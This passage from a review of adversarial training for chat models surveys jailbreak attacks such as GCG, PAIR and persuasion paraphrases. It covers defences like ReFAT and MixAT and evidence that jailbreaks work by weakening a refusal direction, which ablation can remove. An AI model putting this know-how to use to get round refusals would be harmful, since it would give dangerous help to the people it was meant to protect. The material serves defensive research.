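| $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$ | 0.98 |
| $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.90 |
| $1/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.78 |

The formula with $M_{\text{train}}^2$ fits slightly better, although it does not come from the theory. Data from one model and two training lengths are not enough to determine the exponent.

A threshold would also explain the table. After training on 5-token suffixes, longer attacks worked much better, up to about 80 tokens. After training on 20-token suffixes, attack length made no visible difference, although the ratio rises almost fivefold along that row. Perhaps 20-token suffixes are long enough for the model to learn to recognise such suffixes in general, but 5-token suffixes are too short.

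GCG's success rate also didn't grow with suffix length on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Against Mistral trained on 20-token suffixes, GCG succeeded on between 6% and 11% of requests, with no upward trend. Against Llama-3 trained on 30-token suffixes, its success rate fell from 11% with 5-token suffixes to 1% with 120-token ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Most of the correlation for GCG therefore probably comes from the models trained on very short suffixes, where success rates have the most room to vary. Against BEAST, however, training Mistral on 30-token suffixes gave worse protection than training it on 20-token ones, at every attack suffix length.

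#### The attacker's share of the prompt

The linear theory may explain the levelling-off after training at length 5. In the full formula, the damage depends on the attacker's share of the prompt, $M/(N+M)$. The corollary simplifies this share by assuming that suffixes are not much longer than the rest of the prompt. But a harmful request in these tests is usually a single sentence. If it has 20 tokens, a 120-token suffix is six times as long, and the simplification no longer approximates the full formula well.

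For a request of $N = 20$ tokens, the attacker's share rises from 20% with a 5-token suffix to 80% with an 80-token one, but only to 86% with a 120-token one. On the Vicuna-13B copy trained at length 5, this share correlates with GCG's success rate at 0.99, compared with 0.97 for $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$. The 20-token length is a guess, and the difference between the two correlations is tiny. Varying the request length with the suffix fixed would be a much better test, because the share would change and the square-root ratio would not.

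A comparison with another defence, Circuit Breakers, raises a more basic doubt. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content, without using adversarial suffixes in training. On Llama-3-8B, Fu and colleagues found it about as effective as adversarial training with suffixes of length 20. Averaged over the eight attack lengths, GCG succeeded on 4.4% of requests against either defence, and BEAST on about 13%. Resistance to long suffixes evidently does not require training on short ones, so it need not come from the reduced weights in the theorem. On Mistral, however, adversarial training was clearly better. GCG succeeded against it on an average of 8.5% of requests, compared with 23% against Circuit Breakers.

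### Attacks without suffixes

Some jailbreaks rewrite or wrap the request instead of adding a suffix, and the theory's ratio is not defined for them. Fu and colleagues tried two of these jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
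| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

*Columns show the length of the training suffix.*

The DeepInception test puts every request into the same kind of hand-written role-play prompt, so a model can resist it by learning to refuse harmful requests in that form. PAIR is harder to resist because it revises the request for up to ten rounds based on the target's replies.

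Nearly all the protection against PAIR appeared with the shortest training suffixes. The later ups and downs on Vicuna could be chance, because with 100 requests the sampling error on each rate is about five points. Fu and colleagues infer that suffix attacks and other jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms. The benefit of training may also depend only partly on the length of the training suffixes. The rest could come from learning to refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, or simply to refuse more often.

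### What the length experiment cost in usefulness

Fu and colleagues measured usefulness by AlpacaEval win rate, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The trained models had win rates close to or above 50%, which the researchers describe as utility comparable to the reference model's.

The reference, however, is Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Fu and Wang used the same reference and judge and found win rates of 77% for the unmodified Vicuna-7B and between 86% and 91% for Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Those four would have to lose between 36 and 41 percentage points to fall to 50%.

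Either shrinkage or increased refusal would explain a drop in win rate. A better way to tell them apart would be to give the models harmless prompts with worked examples and measure how much they still learn from the examples. AlpacaEval does not measure this, because its prompts are mostly plain instructions.

### The singular-value regulariser

Fu and Wang derived a penalty on unequal singular values from their bound for continuous adversarial training, then tested whether it improves real chat models. They trained each of six models twice, once with the ordinary continuous method and once with the penalty added. Training lasted 60 steps with a perturbation radius of 0.05, and the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

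The researchers tested each model with GCG, BEAST, GCQ, AutoDAN, DeepInception and PAIR, using 20-token suffixes for the first four. They ran each attack prompt five times and averaged the results. The table gives the mean success rate over the six attacks, followed by the win rate.

| Model | Attack success: original | Ordinary method | With regulariser | Win rate: original | Ordinary method | With regulariser |
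|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 8% | 11% | 77% | 37% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 5% | 6% | 91% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 12% | 6% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 2% | 3% | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 13% | 9% | 91% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemma-2B | 22% | 6% | 6% | 64% | 42% | 40% |

Fu and Wang conclude that the regulariser gives a better compromise between robustness and utility. Compared with the ordinary method, Vicuna and Mistral kept much more of their usefulness and lost a little robustness, although PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 became more robust and lost two or three points of win rate. On Llama-2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6%.

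The results for the other two models do not support the conclusion. Gemma's were about the same with either method. Llama-3.1 was about equally robust with either, but adding the regulariser lowered its win rate by a further 16 points, so the ordinary method was clearly better for it.

#### The two methods differ in more than the regulariser

Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the training loss, which trains the model to refuse attacked requests, a weight of 0.5 in the ordinary method but only 0.1 in the version with the regulariser.

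This change alone could explain the results on Vicuna and Mistral, which became more useful and slightly less robust. It is a less plausible explanation for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, where robustness improved, but the experiment cannot rule it out. The experiment lacks a comparison run with a safety weight of 0.1 and no regulariser.

Details such as the loss cut-off can matter a great deal. Both methods stop pushing hard on a loss once it falls below this cut-off, and Xhonneux and colleagues used stricter cut-offs than Fu and Wang did. With the stricter cut-offs, Vicuna's win rate after training with the ordinary method was 24% instead of 37%, but Llama-3.1's was 52% instead of 46%.

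Fu and Wang also varied the perturbation radius from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. As the radius grew, Vicuna was similarly robust under both methods, but its win rate fell quickly under the ordinary method. The linear theory predicts that accuracy falls at larger radii. The safety weights also differed in this comparison, so it does not show that the regulariser prevented the drop.

#### Changing the strength of the regulariser

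If the regulariser caused the improvements, its strength $\beta$ should affect them. Fu and Wang tried six values between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models.

| $\beta$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, win rate | 59% | 57% | 65% | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG success | 14% | 12% | 16% | 30% | 17% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, win rate | 75% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 69% | 72% |
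| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG success | 17% | 18% | 17% | 14% | 15% | 19% |

There is no clear trend. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate jumps to 30% at $\beta = 0.6$ and returns to 17% at 0.8. That swing is larger than any difference in GCG's success rate between the ordinary and regularised methods in the main experiment. This suggests that random variation between training runs could explain some of those differences.

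Fu and Wang attribute the flat results to AdamW, the optimiser they used, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Making a weight's whole gradient five times as large therefore barely changes its update. But $\beta$ multiplies only the regulariser's part of the gradient, so AdamW cancels the effect of changing $\beta$ only where that part dominates.

Suppose the other losses contribute a gradient of 1 to an embedding weight and the regulariser contributes $100\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 changes the total from 21 to 101, and AdamW rescales both to about the same update. If the regulariser contributes $-2\beta$ instead, the total changes from 0.6 to −1, and the weight moves in the opposite direction. The explanation is plausible only if the regulariser dominates the embedding layer's training even at $\beta = 0.2$. Runs with $\beta = 0$ and with values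 much smaller than 0.2 would test this, and the run at zero would also supply the missing comparison for the safety weight.

#### Did the singular values change?

Fu and Wang tracked the singular values of the embedding matrix throughout training. Compared with the ordinary method, the regulariser lowered the largest singular value, raised the smallest and reduced the standard deviation, as intended. However, they acknowledge that the spread may not have been reduced enough.

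This makes it harder to attribute large changes in behaviour, such as Vicuna's 28-point gain in win rate, to the regulariser. The theory would have stronger support if the models whose singular values moved closest together also gained most, or if a larger $\beta$ narrowed the spread further and brought a larger gain. The experiment on strength shows no larger gain from a larger $\beta$.

### Text training and embedding training compared

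The two studies used the same 100 requests and many of the same attack settings, so training on text suffixes can be cautiously compared with training on perturbed embeddings. After Mistral was trained on 20-token suffixes, GCG attacks of the same length had a 7% success rate, where an attack counted as successful if any of ten replies was harmful. After ordinary continuous training, the rate was 25%, even though the model gave only five replies per prompt. Text training also preserved more of the model's usefulness, with a win rate close to or above 50% instead of 16%. But it took 12 hours, while continuous training took about 16 minutes.

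Continuous training did better than text training against PAIR. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 42% of requests after text training at length 20 and on 14% after continuous training. The 14% was measured with five replies instead of ten, but doubling it to allow for this still leaves it well below 42%. The theory of perturbed embeddings does not predict this advantage, because its test attacker can only change inputs within a suffix and cannot rewrite the request. Another possible reason for the advantage is that Vicuna had become more reluctant to answer at all, as its win rate of 37% after continuous training suggests.

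Differences in training length and loss could also contribute to these gaps. *MixAT*, which trains on a combination of text and embedding attacks, examined how chat templates, reduced numerical precision, small added weight matrices and sampling temperature affect adversarial training and its evaluation. It found further blind spots in current methods.

The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest, Vicuna-13B, has 13 billion parameters. Even among these models, results varied widely. Before adversarial training, the six attacks succeeded about three times as often against Vicuna and Mistral as against Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, and the regulariser appeared to help some models but made another worse. These experiments therefore give little basis for predicting whether the suffix-length relationship would hold, or how the regulariser would perform, on larger or more recent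 models.

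## What adversarial training changes inside a language model

The tests on chat models mostly examined how the models replied to attacks. A model that gives its whole prompt less weight can reply in the same way as one that has learned to protect its refusals, so researchers have also compared activations before and after adversarial training. Most of this work concerns one direction in activation space that helps cause refusal. There is fairly strong evidence that jailbreaks weaken the signal along this direction. It is less clear how adversarial training changes that signal, and studies disagree about whether training spreads refusal over more directions.

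### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. To estimate it, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and a set of harmless ones, such as how to make a cake. At a given layer, they record the activation $h(x)$ at the last token of each request and subtract one average from the other:

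$$r = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h(x).$$

Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of $(4, 1)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. Then $r = (3, 0)$, and the strength of a prompt's refusal signal is the first entry of its activation.

So far this is only a correlation. The first entry might be high on harmful requests without having any effect on the reply. To find out, researchers change this one component while the model runs and leave the rest of the activation alone:

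$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat r)\,\hat r + c\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one and $c$ is the value they choose. Setting $c$ to zero removes the component, so an activation of $(4.5, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests but otherwise behaves normally, the component contributes to refusal. Setting $c$ to the harmful average, here 4, does the opposite. It restores a signal that an attack has weakened, which tests whether the attack needed to weaken it.

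Removing one component from an activation may leave it unlike anything the model normally computes, and that alone may make the model fail. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal works through it. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the direction may also mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

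### Jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, examined what jailbreaks do to this signal in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreak templates to 400 harmful requests. For the successful attacks, they calculated the average shift in activation from the original request to the attacked version.

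They then used cosine similarity to compare this shift with $-r$, the direction in which the refusal signal falls. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the small example, an attack that moves an activation from $(4.5, 2)$ to $(1.5, 3)$ shifts it by $(-3, 1)$, which has a similarity of 0.95 to $-r$. In the real models, the shifts from all four attacks were much closer to $-r$ than to a comparison direction calculated from random halves of the same prompts. A meaningless suffix and a role-play template therefore have a similar effect inside the model, although their text has almost nothing in common.

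The similarity alone does not show that attacks succeed because they weaken the signal. Yu and colleagues included only successful attacks, and failed ones might cause the same shift.

Their restoration experiment is stronger evidence. They reran the successful jailbreaks, but reset the refusal component to its average value on the original harmful requests. This made all four attacks largely ineffective on all three models. With the same reset in place, the models' MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point and their MT-Bench scores hardly changed, so the reset did not simply make them refuse everything. The attacks might still work partly by other means, which the restored refusal component is strong enough to override.

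### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal, a defender can simulate them without searching for attack text. Yu and colleagues used this idea to develop refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). The model trains on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that sound harmful. On about half of the training steps, the program subtracts $r$ from the model's activations on the harmful requests, so the model has to refuse without its usual signal. Because training changes the activations, the program recalculates $r$ every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It subtracts $r$ only during training, not when the model is in use.

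The method uses little compute because it needs no search. On average, a training example takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, about a ninth of what continuous adversarial training needs.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the signal comes close to the worst change an attacker could make to the activations, because the refusal direction from the last few layers harmed safety more than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. This test is easy to pass. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries, and in a space that large, even the closest of 99 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 to the most harmful direction, so a direction with a similarity of 0.05 would usually beat all 99.

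But the method does not depend on that argument, and it worked well in the researchers' tests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three judge models. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes the signal. The last column gives the result when the researchers removed the signal directly.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Signal removed |
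|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27 | 30 | 2 | 7 | 53 |
| Refusal training | 28 | 29 | 1 | 7 | 51 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 12 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 37 |
| ReFAT | 13 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 64 | 70 | 77 | 73 | 86 |
| Refusal training | 58 | 43 | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 20 | 46 | 32 | 10 | 67 |
| ReFAT | 17 | 22 | 29 | 7 | 21 |
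| Gemma-7B, original | 61 | 38 | 13 | 26 | 93 |
| Refusal training | 55 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 44 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 64 |
| ReFAT | 12 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 19 |

On Gemma, refusal training reduced GCG's success rate only from 61% to 55%, while ReFAT reduced it to 12%. The two methods differ only in that ReFAT removes the signal, so more practice at refusing cannot explain the gap. ReFAT made the models only slightly less useful. MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point on every model, and the largest fall on MT-Bench was from 7.24 to 6.98, on Llama-3.

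These results suggest that a chat model's refusals normally depend on one strong signal, which jailbreaks weaken. Adversarial training rewards the model for refusing even when that signal is weak, so it appears to learn to use other evidence of harm. Consistent with this, when the signal was removed from the trained Llama-3 model, it often began its reply in a friendly tone, as a jailbroken model would, but then declined to help.

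Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by pushing the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions behind their refusal direction were too uniform, so the training never simulated these changes in language and style. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a related method, DeepRefusal, which also removes the direction at random during training. GCG succeeded against the trained models 2% to 8% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the refusal direction still succeeded up to 36.9% of the time, and CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, up to 73.5%. Either some attacks do not need to weaken the refusal signal, or they weaken it in ways that the training did not simulate.

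#### Does the same explanation cover other methods?

ReFAT was designed around the refusal signal, so its success does not show that continuous adversarial training or R2D2 works in the same way. The last column of the table suggests that continuous training works differently. Relative to the original rates, it reduced GCG's success by 56% to 76%, but reduced the success of directly removing the refusal signal by only 21% to 32%. On Mistral, removing the signal still defeated the model's refusals two times out of three.

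A model trained on perturbed embeddings therefore depends heavily on its refusal signal. It may resist text attacks because the training makes it harder for a prompt's text to weaken that signal. One could check this by measuring how much attacked prompts lower the refusal component before and after training, but Yu and colleagues report these shifts only for the original models.

### Does refusal spread over more directions?

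In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training made a model's refusals depend on relatively few directions. One might have expected it to spread them across many, since it perturbs the hidden layers where the refusal signal is found. Refusals that depended on many directions would be hard to disable by removing just one.

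They compared three versions of the Llama-2-7B chat model: the original, one trained on perturbed embeddings, and one trained on perturbations at its fourth layer. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they recorded the difference between the activations for the two prompts. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions, called components, that account for most of the variation in these differences.

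| Version of Llama-2-7B | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Trained on perturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Latent training concentrated the differences in two directions. The original model has one dominant component, while the latent-trained model has a slightly larger one and a substantial second one. Training on perturbed embeddings spread the differences out a little.

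These percentages describe activations and do not show which directions cause refusal. To test that, Abbas and colleagues removed a refusal direction and measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They first removed each model's own direction, then directions taken from the other models.

| Direction removed | Original | Trained on perturbed embeddings | Trained on perturbed activations |
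|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model's | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The latent-trained model's | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

With its own direction removed, the latent-trained model refused least often, at 16.9%, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the latent-trained model's more concentrated signal makes it more vulnerable to this intervention than the original model. But the 95% confidence intervals for those two models overlap, so the difference could be chance. The embedding-trained model's rate is clearly higher than both.

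That figure reflects a poor estimate of the refusal direction from the embedding-trained model's own averages, rather than refusal being spread over several directions. In the same column, the embedding-trained model refused only 13.7% of requests when the researchers removed the latent-trained model's direction instead, so removing one direction was still enough to disable most of its refusals.

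Removing the same direction from every model also changes the comparison between them, and the latent-trained model then refuses at least as often as the other two in both rows. The first row mixes two effects, the robustness of each model and the accuracy of the direction estimated from it. Latent training seems to improve both, and it makes the direction easier to estimate by making the refusal signal cleaner.

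None of this supports the claim that adversarial training protects a model by spreading refusal over many directions. The claim could still hold for other models or methods, because Abbas and colleagues studied only one model and one type of intervention. They also don't report refusal rates without any removal, so we can't tell from the table how much refusal each model lost.

### How the refusal direction changes during R2D2

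Lan and colleagues tracked the refusal direction during 500 steps of R2D2 training on Mistral-7B. For comparison, they trained a second copy on ordinary conversations for the same number of steps. At several checkpoints, they searched for the direction that best controlled refusal, excluding any whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

They too found no sign that refusal spread out. They measured the effective rank of the directions from different layers and token positions. This rank is 1 if all the directions lie along one line and rises as they spread out, and it stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 in both copies. But each direction is an average over many prompts, so the measure could miss a change where different harmful requests came to trigger refusal in different ways.

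The best direction did move during R2D2 training, from around layer 24 of 32 in the first 100 steps to the very first layer by step 250. This move does not explain R2D2's robustness, because the best direction moved to an early layer even sooner in the comparison copy, which was much less robust. The amount of rotation does not explain it either. By step 500, the main directions had rotated by up to 53° in the comparison copy and 43° in the R2D2 copy. A fixed set of GCG prompts succeeded on 58% of requests against the comparison copy and 25% against the R2D2 copy.

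Removing the best direction from the R2D2 model at step 500 made it refuse more often instead of less often. The success rate of the GCG prompts fell from 25% to 0.3%, and refusals of harmless prompts that sound risky rose from 23% to 36%. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions at that layer, the model refused 97% of these harmless prompts. The same interventions had much weaker effects on the comparison copy.

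So the direction at this stage cannot be a refusal signal like the one Yu and colleagues describe, because their models complied more without that signal. The direction may carry information that the model needs to tell safe requests from harmful ones. A model trained by R2D2 to refuse might then refuse by default whenever that information is missing. Lan and colleagues conclude only that a few directions control refusal in this model and also affect its usefulness.

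Their results come from one model and one training run per method. The robustness they set out to explain is also limited, since 61% of the new GCG attacks they generated against the R2D2 model at step 500 succeeded.

### The wording of refusals also matters

Adversarial training often teaches a model only a few stock refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found evidence that this repetition alone can concentrate refusal in one direction. The study covers only supervised training on refusals in a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, not adversarial training, but the same effect could also influence the other measurements.

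The argument starts from the first token of a refusal. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation on example $i$ is

$$g_i = \bar u_i - u_{t_i}.$$

Here $u_{t_i}$ is the output vector of the token the refusal should start with, and $\bar u_i$ is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", all the gradients share the term $-u_{\text{I}}$. Training then tends to push the activations of all harmful prompts in the same direction.

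Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 when all the rows point along one line. For the matrix that records the first tokens of the refusals, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. In a training set with 40 refusals, it is 1 if they all start with the same token, and 13.3 if their first tokens are spread as evenly as possible over 16 different tokens, since the most common ones then appear three times each.

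To test whether variety matters, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies differed only in how many distinct opening tokens the refusals used, from 1 to 16. Labunets compared them when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing the refusal direction had less effect. Because Labunets varied the training data directly, this is better evidence than a correlation across existing models. But it shows only that removing one direction is no longer enough, since Labunets did not test whether removing several would work as well as before.

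The results of Abbas and colleagues partly fit this pattern. A first component that explains 49% of the differences corresponds to a stable rank of about 2.0, compared with 2.3 after embedding training and 1.9 after latent training. The order of these stable ranks matches the order of the models' refusal rates after removing each model's own direction. With three models this could easily be a coincidence, and the match disappears after removing the same direction from all of them.

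Labunets's result suggests that if two training methods use differently worded refusals, a difference in their refusal directions may come from the wording and not from the attack used in training. Future comparisons could check whether both methods use the same refusals.

### Features and circuits in GPT-2

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared a wider range of internal changes in GPT-2 Small, which is not a chat model and does not refuse requests. One copy continued ordinary training on a billion tokens of web text, and six others trained on the same text with perturbed embeddings. An embedding attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the most robust copy's loss by 0.36.

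Elimadi tested the copies on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Every copy answered more than 99% correctly. To see what the copies used to answer, Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the two main ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On these sentences, 1,612 features were active in the ordinary copy and 1,196 in the most robust one, 26% fewer.

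This count is only a correlation, because an active feature may not affect the answer. Elimadi therefore also looked for the circuit, the set of internal connections that produces the behaviour. The method keeps some connections at their normal values and gives the others the values they would have if the names were swapped. It then measures how many connections must stay normal to preserve a given share of the model's preference for the right name.

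| Share of the preference preserved | Ordinary copy | Most robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

*Connections needed, out of 32,491.*

The ordinary copy gets most of its preference from a small circuit and the rest from thousands of connections that each contribute a little. The robust copy depends much less on these weak connections. All six adversarially trained copies needed fewer connections than the ordinary one at 90% and 95%, as did another trained on different text.

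This resembles the theory of robust features, in which adversarial training makes a model stop using many weak cues that an attacker could reverse. Elimadi also cites earlier work by the same author, which found that robust models represent fewer features and that most of the features they lose are non-robust. But a weak connection inside a network is different from a weak cue in the input, and the circuit experiment does not test whether an attacker could exploit the connections that the robust copy no longer needs.

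### Has anyone measured what the in-context theory predicts?

The theories of short suffixes and perturbed embeddings barely deal with refusal. They predict that adversarial training lowers a model's response to every example in its prompt, including harmless ones. None of the studies of the refusal direction measured this effect. Fu and Wang tracked the singular values of the embedding matrix, which affect the response only indirectly.

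Elimadi's results come closest, and one of them fits the prediction. In another task, GPT-2 reads a sentence that gives the year an event began and has to predict a later year for its end. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the others. It fell almost steadily as robustness increased, from 0.67 in the ordinary copy to 0.44 in the most robust one.

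A model that responded less to its prompt would behave like this. It would still favour the right years, but by a smaller margin. It could also keep choosing the right name in the other task, because accuracy on that task depends only on which name gets the higher score. However, perturbed embeddings may instead make similar numbers hard to tell apart, which would harm predictions about years more than a choice between two names.

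Elimadi also measured how the variance of the activations is spread across directions. With stronger adversarial training, the variance fell off faster from the highest-variance directions to the lowest. Similarly, the ridge-like term in the suffix theory shrinks the model's weights most in low-variance directions. The resemblance is loose, because the theorem describes the weights a one-layer model applies to examples, while Elimadi measured the activations of a twelve-layer model.

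If adversarial training makes a chat model respond less to its prompt in general, the model would learn less from harmless worked examples, and attacks would lower its refusal signal less. Comparing the same model before and after adversarial training would test this directly.

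## How robustness depends on the attacks seen in training, and whether models merely refuse more

Researchers can directly test two of the candidate explanations by changing the examples used in adversarial training. If training works by coverage, a model should gain most against attacks like those it trained on, and adding a new kind of attack should help more than adding more examples of an old kind. If training merely makes the model refuse more, its robustness should rise and fall with how often it refuses harmless requests.

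### More training and larger models

A model's exposure to attacks during training can be measured by suffix length, which Fu and colleagues varied, or by the number of training rounds. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied both the number of rounds and the size of the model. They worked mostly with classifiers, made by replacing a language model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 to 14 billion in the Qwen2.5 family. The tasks included spotting spam and judging which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless.

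In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples with ten-token GCG suffixes, optimised against the current model, and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round used so much more compute that smaller models needed less compute overall.

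Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that size also helped unevenly across three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat model, with the benefit depending on the type of attack.

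Attackers also gained steadily from extra compute. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate $\rho$ and the attacker's compute $\kappa$ roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b \kappa^a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. If $a$ is 0.5, for example, an attacker who spends four times as much doubles the odds of success, which turns a 10% success rate into 18%. Adversarial training lowers this curve but does not abolish it. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that cost ten times as much as one such attack, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

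The researchers then calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on spam as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute meant the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much. The balance moved in the defender's favour as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack. That conclusion extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. However, a defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a new search for every email.

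### Which unseen attacks the training covers

Training on GCG suffixes also protected the classifiers against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack, roughly in proportion to their robustness against GCG. Training on random-token suffixes, a weak attack, helped much less. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less.

How well the training protected models depended heavily on where the attack string appeared in the prompt. Howe and colleagues trained models on attack suffixes, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through the prompt. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the prompt, training on suffixes did not reliably protect any model.

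This result counts against the idea that training simply makes a model less sensitive to every part of its prompt. In the linear theory, order makes no difference, so such a model should resist the same string wherever it appears. Howe and colleagues found that protection fades as the attack moves away from its position in training, as coverage predicts. The evidence isn't decisive, because a string at the start can influence how the model processes everything after it, which may make it a stronger attack. Howe and colleagues also used only one random seed, and their classifiers had learned each task in fine-tuning, not from examples in the prompt.

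### Combining text and embedding attacks

The robustness of chat models also depends on the kind of attack. *MixAT* compares several training methods on Zephyr-7B, a chat model that answers 85% of plainly worded harmful requests before any adversarial training. The PAP attack rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack worked, including some not listed.

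| Training attacks | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Human-written | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| PAP paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases and perturbed embeddings, separately | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
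| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2 and training on paraphrases each almost completely stop the attack used in training, but leave the attack used to train the other about half as effective as before, or more. Both also give some protection against PAIR, so the models learned more than the exact form of their training attacks.

In half of its training batches, MixAT paraphrases harmful requests and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrases, while in the other half it perturbs the original requests. A small perturbation can only reach points near its starting text, so starting from a paraphrase lets the attacker search regions that perturbing the original wording would miss.

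Most of the gain comes from having both kinds of attack in the training data. Using them separately cut the worst-case rate on Zephyr to 22.5%, and applying one on top of the other lowered it to 15%, a difference of only three requests. Applying them together also did better on Llama-3-8B, by five requests. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples closed most of the remaining gap against GCG, but training then took 16 hours instead of about two.

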